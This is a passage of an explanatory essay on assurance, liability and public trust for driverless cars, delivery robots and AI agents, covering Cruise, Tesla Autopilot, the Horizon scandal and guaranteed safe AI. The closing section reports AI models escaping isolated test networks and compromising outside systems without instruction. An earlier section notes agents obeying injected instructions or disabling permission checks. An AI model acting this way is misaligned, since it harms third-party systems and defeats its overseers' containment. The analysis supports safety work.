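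Riding in a driverless car, for example, is evidence that raises people's trust without helping them judge whether that trust is deserved. According to Marketplace, 83% of people who had taken a robotaxi had a better opinion of driverless cars afterwards. Pew Research Center found that 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be very or extremely comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of those who had not. However, people who choose to ride are probably less worried to begin with. Living near robotaxis seems to have less effect. Most residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, remain sceptical that robotaxis are safe, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

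But one safe ride is almost no evidence that a car rarely injures people. By Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate, a car ten times as dangerous as a human driver would still have a 99.98% chance of completing a five-mile trip without an injury crash. The passenger learns little beyond whether the car brakes smoothly and stops at red lights. Workshop participants also valued videos, because "seeing is believing", but a company can choose which clips to publish.

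### Would people believe a proof?

There seems to be little direct research on whether people without technical training believe formal proofs, or understand that a proof depends on its assumptions. None of these surveys and experiments showed anyone a proof. People could ignore a proof that deserves their confidence, or hear "proved safe" and assume the proof covers everything. The second mistake is easy to make, and VIPER's first commercial customer, an engineering company, felt misled about how much of the chip had been proved correct.

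Some evidence suggests that people can think in terms of conditions. When YouGov asked 1,000 British adults about driverless taxis in October 2025, 22% said they would be comfortable in one only in good weather. Workshop participants readily understood what an operational design domain was and wanted to know whether it included their own roads. But understanding a limit may not change how people behave. In Stewart's experiment with traffic signs, different descriptions of the system's capability did not affect how many errors people noticed.

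A proof may also fail to address people's main worry. In a representative survey of 1,053 Londoners for the London Assembly in June 2026, the most common concern, mentioned by 48%, was how driverless vehicles would respond to unexpected situations. Those may be the situations that the engineers left out of their model.

Researchers could test this with the delivery robot by telling some participants only that engineers had tested it, and others that a mathematical proof shows it never hits a stationary obstacle. Some of the second group would also read a list of the proof's assumptions, such as a dry floor and a clean sensor. Everyone would then estimate how likely the robot is to hit a bench on dry pavement, a bench on ice, and a running child. If the list works, the people who read it should be confident about the dry pavement and much less confident about the ice and the child. If people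 told about the proof without the list are equally confident in all three cases, mentioning the proof creates trust that the proof does not justify.

### "Certification theatre" and participatory verification

Salehi Fathabadi (2026) warns in *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI* that verification without public understanding can become "certification theatre", where a system satisfies its formal requirements but nobody addresses people's concerns about understanding it, controlling it and holding someone accountable. The British workshops make this warning more serious, because if people trust certificates more than any other evidence, a certificate that leaves out what they care about could still reassure them.

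Her remedy is "participatory verification", which involves the people affected by a system throughout the process:

1. In workshops, they say what matters to them, such as safety, fairness or privacy.
2. Engineers translate these values into formal constraints, and the participants check the translations with the help of plain language, diagrams and example situations.
3. Where values conflict, the participants negotiate a compromise.
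4. Engineers prove that the model respects the constraints.
5. They explain what they have proved and under which assumptions. Participants can challenge the assumptions.

She illustrates this with driverless cars at a junction. One constraint is that whenever pedestrians are present, their safety has priority over the flow of traffic. Another is that users must be given an explanation they can understand for every routing decision, and must be able to override the decision. She also proposes dividing responsibility for an outcome among the vehicles, the junction's controller and other parts of the system, in shares that add up to 1.

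These constraints leave the hardest decisions open, because the formulas contain terms such as "priority" and "comprehensible" without defining how to measure them. If "priority" meant that cars must stop whenever somebody is standing on the pavement, no traffic would get through a busy junction. Salehi Fathabadi acknowledges that a few workshop participants may not represent millions of road users. Her paper proposes this approach but does not test whether it would improve people's trust or understanding.

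Inviting the public to challenge assumptions seems the most promising part, and the British workshops give it some support. Drivers from Norfolk asked who would keep the sensors clean and what a car would do if it lost its data connection. They wanted it to recognise horses and to reverse on single-track lanes. An engineer could turn each of these into an assumption to monitor or a requirement to prove. People who know a road can often notice what a model of it leaves out without reading any formulas.

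### Trusting institutions, as with aircraft

One reply to Salehi Fathabadi is that the public doesn't need to understand verification. Airline passengers don't read the proofs about flight software. A workshop participant said of planes, "You just trust in all the past generations", and expected to want less evidence about driverless cars once they too were familiar. Another participant would believe whatever the government said about the safety of driverless cars, assuming it had done all the testing. This kind of trust is sensible, because nobody has the time or knowledge to check every machine they depend on.

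The comparison with aircraft works only if the institutions overseeing autonomous systems are as good as those in aviation. Aviation authorities have a long safety record, and independent investigators publish the causes of accidents. Even so, people who boarded a Boeing 737 MAX reasonably but mistakenly trusted an authority that had received only fragmentary information about MCAS.

The institutions that oversee driverless cars are newer and less complete. Britain's authorisation scheme is not yet operating. In the United States, a driverless car, unlike an aircraft, does not need approval from federal experts before it goes into use. In YouGov's American survey, 71% of respondents wanted more regulation of driverless cars.

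People who can't judge a proof can still judge an institution. They can find out whether the institution depends on the companies it assesses, whether it publishes its reasons, and whether it has ever refused or withdrawn a permit. California's decision to bar Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 may have made some people more afraid of driverless cars. But it also gave them a better reason to trust the permit for city streets, because they had seen the state restrict a company when problems appeared.

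## Does a guarantee hold up after an accident?

Three years before California barred Waymo from its freeways, the state took the driverless cars of a competitor, Cruise, off all its roads. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), had been running a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged an injured woman along the street, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permit. The department complained, among other things, that Cruise had not told it about the dragging.

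### What Cruise told officials

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out who had known what, and when. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, gives this sequence for the night of 2 October and the next day:

- **9:29 pm.** A Nissan with a human driver hits a woman who has stepped into the road against a red light, and throws her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hits her too, then pulls over and drags her about 20 ft (6 m).
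- **12:16 am.** Cruise's press staff draft a note telling reporters that the car stopped immediately after the impact. They don't yet know that this is false.
- **3:45 am.** An engineer tells colleagues on an internal channel about the dragging.
- **6:28 am.** Staff receive a link to a 45-second video that shows it.
- **Later that day.** Staff brief the mayor's office, the federal road safety agency NHTSA and the Department of Motor Vehicles. More than 100 employees have heard about the dragging by now, including some of those giving the briefings. They play the video, or try to, over poor internet connections. Nobody mentions the dragging.

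According to CarExpert's *GM's driverless car division admits failings after pedestrian collision*, the car misclassified the impact as a side-on collision, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.

Cruise was more open with some officials than with others. Its staff discussed the dragging with the city's police, fire and transport departments, and NHTSA received the video within hours. Reporters saw only a clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman. Executives concentrated on correcting early news reports that had blamed Cruise and left out the Nissan. According to Fortune (2024), they meant to let the "video speak for itself" in the briefings and expected officials to ask questions.

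The Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it only part of the video and that the department had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise could not disprove this. Its car had filmed the accident with nine cameras, but a forensic review could not establish which video its staff had played to the department.

The department suspended the permit on 24 October. Federal prosecutors and the financial regulator later also opened investigations, according to Smart Cities Dive. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. It had interviewed 88 employees and contractors but no regulators. Smith (2024), a law professor, pointed out that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed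 to pay $500,000. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and California's utilities commission $112,500.

Cruise never resumed its driverless service. GM stopped funding it in December 2024, citing the cost and the competition, after spending more than $10 billion. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million. Losing the permit and the regulators' trust did far more damage, although GM might have given up anyway.

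A regulator can recheck a proof without trusting the company, but it usually relies on the company to report failures. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a fleet had a serious failure last month. If the company reports 99% of such failures, hearing nothing lowers that chance to about 0.1%. If the company reports only half of them, hearing nothing lowers it to about 5%. When an official discovers that a company has left something out, all the months without a report become weaker evidence of safety. The regulator also relies on the company to report when a proof's assumptions fail, since often only the company knows that its brakes or sensors have performed worse than the proof assumed.

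### The Benavides verdict

A regulator mainly wants to know whether a machine will be safe in future, while a court has to decide whether it was defective in a particular accident. In an American civil case, the injured person normally has to show that it more likely than not was. A good average record helps the manufacturer only a little, because a car that is safer than most may still have the defect that caused the crash. The manufacturer's public safety claims can even count against it, as evidence of what drivers had reason to expect.

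On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through a junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h). It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

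Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's speed control. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla had also said it could not find data that the car had saved about the crash, but an expert working for the victims recovered the data from the car's computer. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not hidden anything on purpose.

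In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Its share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company and deter others. According to Michigan Public (2025), the two sides had agreed before the trial to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, but they disagree about which compensation counts. Tesla says it is only its own share, which would bring its total down to $172 million. The victims' side says it is the full $129 million, which would leave the limit with no effect.

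The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. On 9 July several groups, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), filed briefs supporting Tesla. Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The case was still pending in August.

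In the appeal, a business coalition objects that the verdict would create a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). If the court agrees, any manufacturer could more easily defend leaving out a safeguard by showing that its competitors leave it out too. Industry practice would be a poor test of safety, since a whole industry can share a wrong assumption, as the aviation industry did about pilots before the 737 MAX crashes.

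### What a product's name promises

A name such as "Autopilot" or "Full Self-Driving" is an assurance claim too short to state its assumptions. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that Tesla had broken state law by using these terms misleadingly (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The department had started the case in 2023. It said that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles when the advertisements appeared and still could not (Fox Business, *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*).

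The administrative judge wrote of a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV instead gave the company 60 days to change its marketing, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing. It had already changed the name "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise. In February, the DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that the company would keep its licences. The case took more than two years, during which people kept buying cars marketed with the old names.

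Britain plans to restrict such names before driverless cars go on sale. The Automated Vehicles Act lets the government reserve certain terms for vehicles it has authorised as self-driving. Mondaq's *The UK's automated vehicles (AV) regime is moving into its next phase* (2026) lists the proposed terms: "self-driving", "driving itself", "driverless", "automated vehicle" and "automated driving". The Act also makes it an offence to market an unauthorised vehicle in a way that is likely to make users think it can drive itself, even if the marketing uses none of these terms.

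Neither approach deals with a claim such as "mathematically proven safe". A company could say this about an authorised vehicle in Britain without telling customers what the proof assumes.

### The EU's new rules for defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. The October accident in Tallinn, in which a delivery robot reportedly crossed a junction on red, therefore falls under the 1985 directive.

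Both directives make a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful. Under the new one, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers how the company presented the product, how people could be expected to use it, and whether it can keep learning after the sale. A misleading name is part of how the company presented the product, so it can make a defect easier to prove.

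Software now clearly counts as a product, whether it runs on the machine or on a remote server. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers did not supply it commercially. As long as a manufacturer controls a product's software, it is responsible for defects that an update introduces and for failing to supply an update needed for safety. Without this rule, makers of driverless cars could have avoided liability by arguing that a car had no defects when they sold it.

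Someone injured by a driverless car rarely has access to its code or records. Under the new directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may see a document, and it may require the company to present complicated material clearly.

The claimant must still prove the defect, the harm and the connection between them, but the court presumes a defect in any of these situations:

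1. The company does not disclose the evidence that the court ordered it to disclose.
2. The product breaks a compulsory safety rule that exists to prevent this kind of harm.
3. An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.
4. Technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant has shown that one is likely.

The company can try to rebut the presumption. It can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may exclude this defence. Official approval is not a complete defence, because a car may meet every UN requirement and still be defective. However, the manufacturer is not liable if the law required the feature that caused the harm.

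### A proof and its assumptions in a lawsuit

The VIPER lawsuit ended before any judge ruled on a claim of proof, so there is little precedent. But the general rules suggest how such a case could go. Suppose a company in the EU sells the delivery robot from the first example, along with the proof that it never hits a stationary obstacle and a list of the proof's assumptions.

| Accident | What the injured person can argue | What the company can argue |
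|---|---|---|
| The robot hits someone standing still on dry pavement | The robot did what the company had proved it would never do, so an assumption was false or the model was wrong | The records show which part failed, so its supplier should share the cost |
| The robot hits someone standing still on ice | The list shows that the company knew the brakes might not be enough on ice | It told operators not to use the robot in frost |
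| A running child collides with the robot | The proof does not cover people who move, although pavements are full of them | The records show that the robot had already stopped |

If the collision happened on dry pavement, the proof helps the injured person more than the company. The company cannot use the proof to argue that a collision that happened was impossible. The injured person does not have to find the faulty part, and a court could well call the collision an obvious malfunction.

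Both sides can then use the proof to narrow down the cause. If the robot's records show that it braked at only 0.8 m/s² instead of 1 m/s², it needed about 1.7 m to stop and had only 1.5 m. It would have hit the person at just under 0.6 m/s. Weak braking fully explains the accident, so nobody has to search the software for another cause. The two sides still have to establish whether the brakes were badly made, which makes the manufacturer liable, or the operator had neglected them, which gives the manufacturer a much better defence. Without records of the braking, the manufacturer can't show any of this.

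The ice is more awkward for the company. It addressed its warning to operators, and the person on the pavement never saw it. A court may decide that the robot should have refused to start in frost, since the company could expect operators to send robots out in winter. The company can hardly argue that nobody could have known about the danger, because it wrote "the floor is not icy" in its own list.

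This gives lawyers a reason to advise developers to write down as few assumptions as possible. The new disclosure rules partly remove that incentive, because a court can order a company to compile a document from information it already holds, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. But the rules cannot produce an analysis that the company never did. A company without a list would also struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care, which still matters in negligence claims and when an American jury considers punitive damages. A careful developer is probably better off with the list, provided that it acts on each item, because a company that lists a danger and does nothing about it is in the worst position.

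### The presumption that a computer was working

The machine's records are central evidence in all of these disputes. English criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025).

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been operating properly, and that any faults had not affected its output. Parliament repealed the section on the advice of the Law Commission, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

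The Post Office used evidence from Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, to prosecute the people who ran its branches. Horizon showed shortfalls that did not exist. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the 11 years before. The yearly number rose roughly sevenfold, which should itself have raised doubts about Horizon. A defendant could rebut the presumption that the computer was working properly only with evidence that was hard to get without access to the system, as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out, and the Post Office controlled that access.

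In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the convictions. It called the prosecutions "an affront to the conscience of the court" because of the Post Office's failures in investigation and disclosure, according to the Criminal Cases Review Commission's *39 Convictions Quashed in Post Office Cases*. An Act of Parliament quashed the remaining convictions in 2024. By the end of September 2026 more than 14,000 people had received over £1.7 billion in compensation, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

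The presumption made these convictions easier, but restoring the old rule would not be enough to prevent others. Before Horizon, some branches used accounting software called Capture, which probably also produced false losses. In March 1998, with section 69 still in force, a court convicted the sub-postmaster Narinder Aujla of theft after Capture showed £10,000 missing. He spent four months in prison. The Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Third Post Office 'Capture' conviction referred by CCRC* announced in November 2026 that the Court of Appeal would consider his case. A formal statement that a computer was working properly does not protect a defendant if the person making it has not looked for faults or keeps quiet about them.

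Reform has been slow. In February 2026 members of the House of Lords proposed bringing back section 69. In March they proposed a more flexible rule that would admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. They withdrew both proposals after the minister indicated that she preferred to change the rules of court. Lord Arbuthnot, one of the members behind the proposals, noted that France, Germany and India are stricter about computer evidence and that their criminal courts still function (Parallel Parliament).

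In May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which is responsible for those rules, approved draft changes for consultation with the Lords concerned. According to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026), it also discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every case that a computer was working. That worry is reasonable, since almost every prosecution now includes evidence from a phone, a camera or a database. But the amended rules that took effect in October do not include the change, so the presumption remains.

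For driverless cars, the most important record may be the one that shows who was driving. If a car's log shows that the human took over two seconds before a crash, a driver accused of dangerous driving would have to cast doubt on the log without access to the software that wrote it. A proof that the software records every handover correctly would be a better reason to believe the log than a presumption, because the driver's expert could check the proof and its assumptions. Those assumptions could fail if, for example, the clock was wrong or the steering wheel sensor registered a resting hand as a takeover. The expert would need to see both the proof and the log's raw data.

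### Harm when every part met its specification

An accident can happen even when all the records are correct. Suppose one supplier guarantees that a delivery robot's sensor detects obstacles from 1.5 m away, and another proves that the robot can stop within 1.425 m. If the sensor sits 10 cm behind the robot's front edge, the robot has only 1.4 m in which to stop and may hit the obstacle, even though both suppliers met their specifications. The company that combined the parts is still an obvious candidate for blame, since it was responsible for checking how they fit together.

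With learned components, it can be harder to find anyone at fault. Suppose a specification allows a pedestrian detector to miss one person in a million, and a fleet passes 10 million people a year. The detector can miss ten people a year and still meet the specification. If a car injures one of them, every engineer may have done careful work, and the regulator may have approved a sensible limit. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a "responsibility gap". He argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can control it and predict what it will do, and that the makers of learning machines increasingly cannot.

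Others doubt that there is a gap in responsibility, because somebody chose to put the machine on the road and accepted the limit of one in a million. This seems partly right, but choosing an acceptable risk is different from injuring someone through carelessness, and few people would want to punish an engineer for making that choice. Much depends on whether the injured person needs compensation, someone to blame or an explanation.

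Compensation is the easiest to arrange. The EU's directive makes the manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect without proof of carelessness, although a court could still decide that a detector which misses one person in a million is as safe as people are entitled to expect, and therefore not defective. Under a British law of 2018, when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, who doesn't have to prove a defect. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. A public fund could compensate victims where no insurer is liable.

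Blame is harder to assign, and it tends to fall on the nearest person. After the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, prosecutors charged the car's operator but not Uber. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself. Instead, the company that obtained the authorisation is responsible to the regulator, which can fine it. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a legal status for robots as "electronic persons". More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, with good reason, because a robot has no money of its own and cannot feel punishment, while its manufacturer might avoid both paying and being punished.

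The British Act follows aviation's example by providing for inspectors who investigate incidents with automated vehicles to reduce future risks, without deciding who is to blame. They can require people to hand over information, which is important after a case like Cruise's. They could also check a car's records against each assumption in its safety case and publish which ones had failed. If none had, they could say that the limit itself was too generous, without blaming any individual driver, engineer or supplier.

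## Can AI agents be given such guarantees?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as sending emails, running code or paying bills. A delivery robot can only hit things near it, so a proof about it needs a model of only a few metres of pavement. An agent with an internet connection, however, can affect almost anything that other computers control, and users can give it tasks its developers never thought of.

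### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argued that dangerous AI systems should have to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants. They did not think that testing alone could show this. ChatGPT went through months of testing, they point out, and users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Their alternative, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

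- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification in the world model, and issues a certificate that other people can check.

The delivery robot's guarantee had the same ingredients. Here the verifier also lets the AI's plans take effect only if they pass the check. Nobody then has to prove anything about the billions of numbers inside the AI, just as nobody had to verify the learned planner behind the robot's brake guard.

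In the formal definition, a policy π is the rule the AI uses to choose its actions. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next. The specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a value ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody is harmed. The verifier calculates or estimates this value, and the AI passes if it falls within a permitted range. Dalrymple and colleagues would like the public to help decide that range.

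The model returns a set of distributions because some events have no known probability. Suppose an AI runs a warehouse, and an accident requires a sensor fault whose probability is somewhere between one in 10 million and one in a million per hour. The verifier has to use the worst value, so the probability of an accident over 1,000 hours is at most 0.1%.

That bound depends on the model's accuracy. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000, this lower bound is 99% for 100 steps, 90% for 1,000 and 37% for 10,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving an AI for a limited time, after which it must pass again or switch to a safe mode. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, which is about as hard as justifying the claim that a simple backup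 system has a 1% chance of being imperfect.

Each part can be more or less rigorous. The table shows some of the levels that Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish.

| Part | Lowest level | Some levels in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None | 1: a learned simulator that nobody can inspect; 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: no model needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
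| Specification (0–7) | None | 2: rules in ordinary language that another AI interprets; 3: formal rules for a few properties | 7: everything people might want, in every situation |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 2: standardised tests; 4: an automated search for failures; 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

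They consider a verifier strong enough only from level 8, where a search for failures has a known limit on how much it has left unchecked. A system can also score high on one scale and low on another. For example, a level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator establishes little beyond how the AI behaves in that simulator.

### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Critics object that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has an adequate symbolic description of most of the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to check its landing software for internal faults, but they did not prove that the rover would land. By one analysis, software causes about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even perfect software would leave most of that risk.

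Guarantees are even harder to give in biology. The 2024 proposal includes the example of an AI that checks orders for synthetic DNA and verifies that the risk from each sequence stays below a bound. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The critics add that a proof that a drone cannot crash would be very valuable, so somebody would already be using such proofs if they were practical.

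Defenders of the proposal answer that a model doesn't have to be precise if all its errors are on the safe side. A DNA checker could refuse any sequence that codes for a protein that might let a virus into a human cell. It would not need to predict the course of an illness, though it would also block some useful gene therapies. A simpler machine would make only sequences on an approved list.

The approved list is better because the proof then needs no biology. The machine only has to compare strings of letters, and a safety board decides what goes on the list. The protein check covers only one route to harm. A sequence that codes for a poison could be dangerous without helping a virus enter a cell.

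The argument about money is only partly right. Researchers have proved that robots stop in time and that aircraft avoid each other, but always under conditions about brakes, pilots and so on. Nobody has an unconditional proof that a drone cannot crash, but guaranteed safe AI does not require one.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that this would mean sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This inference is hasty, because an attacker needs one plan that works and can correct mistakes along the way, while a verifier has to rule out every harmful plan. The AI's knowledge of the world may also be in a form that people cannot read or check.

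Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a software-testing tool used by about a million developers, makes a different objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that verification only moves the problem, because a developer with a world model, a specification and a verifier still has to convince people that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time listing specific dangers and asking why each would or would not happen.

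The published reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, but doing so does not make the resulting guarantee strong, and Hatfield-Dodds's method would also produce a list of assumptions.

Moving a problem is still progress if it becomes easier to solve. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Someone who wants to be sure that a chess program never makes an illegal move should therefore check its moves against the rules and ignore how it chooses them. Whether this works for other tasks depends on how much the world model has to contain:

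| Task | What the world model has to contain | Do the replies succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a program from one language to another | The rules of both languages and the permitted inputs | Yes |
| Making only approved DNA sequences | The list and the workings of the machine | Yes, but experts have to get the list right |
| Balancing an electricity grid | The limits of the equipment and a range for demand | Mostly, if a simple backup can take over |
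| Giving advice in conversation | What people will do with the advice | No |

For the grid, a monitor can compare the real voltages with those the model predicts and hand over control to the backup when they disagree. A conditional guarantee needs someone to check its conditions, though some critics regard this monitoring as an admission that there is no guarantee. The check is useful as long as the disagreement shows up before any damage is done.

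Conversation has no such fallback, because a cautious model would have to allow for every use a reader might make of an answer, including harmful ones, and the verifier would then reject nearly everything. A less cautious model would have to predict how people will behave. Defenders of the proposal concede that it does not suit chatbots. Its medical example has a similar weakness, because the specification, to "precisely diagnose diseases", restates the goal without defining it.

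### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI. It started in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, a lead author of the proposal, and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to put AI behind gatekeepers in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only this way.

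ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. In November 2025 it cancelled a strand that would have given £18 million to one organisation to develop specialised AI for the work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA also cancelled the second round of projects on physical systems but let the first round finish, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. One first-round team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of the chain's processes.

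The agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely too. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, acknowledges this in *Safeguarded AI*, the new plan she wrote in May 2026. ARIA had hoped companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, but they did. This undermines the original plan, because a gatekeeper gives little protection if people can use an equally powerful AI without one.

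The £18 million now funds an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to write models and proofs, and that people can use to check them. More than 20 teams have worked on its mathematical language. ARIA is also funding eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for these projects, describes software as a favourable case because a network attack consists of sending bits through wires, so engineers can in principle describe everything an attacker could do. The call notes that this description leaves out threats such as tricking employees, misconfigured systems, tampering with supplies and physical side channels (signals that leak from the hardware). It estimates that attacks without trickery or tampering with supplies account for 30–40% of the cost of all cyberattacks.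 Because a specification may be incomplete, an independent team will spend one week in every eight trying to break the proved systems.

The critics' objections are weakest for this kind of task. ARIA says it made the change because of the speed of AI progress, so the change does not show that guarantees for physical systems are unachievable. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy and transport, but the programme has little more than a year left and may end without a large test of the original idea.

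### What a permission check covers

Developers can already prove narrower guarantees about what an agent is allowed to do. Suppose a company lets an agent pay invoices. Every payment goes through a permission check, a short conventional program that approves it only if the recipient is on a list of suppliers, the amount is at most £500, and the day's total stays within £2,000. If s is the day's total so far and x is the new payment, the program requires s + x ≤ 2,000 and, after approving the payment, replaces s with s + x. The total starts at 0 and no approved payment can take it above 2,000, so s ≤ 2,000 is an invariant.

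This proof needs no world model, and it holds even if the agent misunderstands its task or obeys instructions that a criminal has hidden in an email. But it covers only the amounts and recipients of payments that go through the check. It leaves open several ways to lose money:

- **Wrong payments.** The agent can pay an approved supplier £500 for goods that never arrived, four times a day.
- **Other routes.** If the agent can open the bank's website with a saved password, it can pay without going through the check.
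- **Changes to the list.** An agent with permission to edit supplier records can add a recipient.
- **Simultaneous requests.** The proof assumes that the program handles one payment at a time. If two copies both read a total of £1,800 and each approves £200, the total becomes £2,200.

Amazon's engineers have proved properties of this kind for Cedar, an open-source language for writing access rules. Cedar refuses a request unless some rule permits it, and a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it. The proofs are about a model of Cedar, so the engineers give the model and the program that customers use the same random requests and compare the results. The proofs don't establish that a customer has written sensible rules, so Cedar can work as proved and still let an agent delete every file if the rules permit it.

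A permission check also needs protection from the agent, which could otherwise switch the check off or change the check's memory. An operating system can provide this protection by isolating programs from each other. seL4, an operating system core, has machine-checked proofs of this isolation, but they took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. In a US military research programme, vehicles with verified components, one of them a helicopter that can carry a crew, withstood sustained attacks by testers. AI can now reduce the work of producing such proofs, but developers would still have to find every route by which the agent can act.

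### Tests that were not isolated

AI developers test how well their models can attack computers by having them attack practice targets on a closed network. The safety argument has the form of a guarantee that if the network has no route to the outside, nothing the model does there can harm an outside system. In 2026 several developers discovered that their networks did have a route to the outside.

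In July, OpenAI was testing models with reduced safeguards to measure their full abilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused the research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and examined each kind of work before resuming it.

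It happened again on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's disclosure.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

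These tests seemed to have two safeguards, the closed network and whatever reluctance the model has to attack real systems. Telling the model that nothing was real weakened that reluctance, and the developers felt able to say so only because they believed the network was closed, so this one false assumption undermined both safeguards.

The OpenAI incidents also differ from a robot's brakes failing on ice because a capable model may search a network for a way out. Years of testing weaker models without incident is therefore poor evidence that the same network will contain a stronger one.

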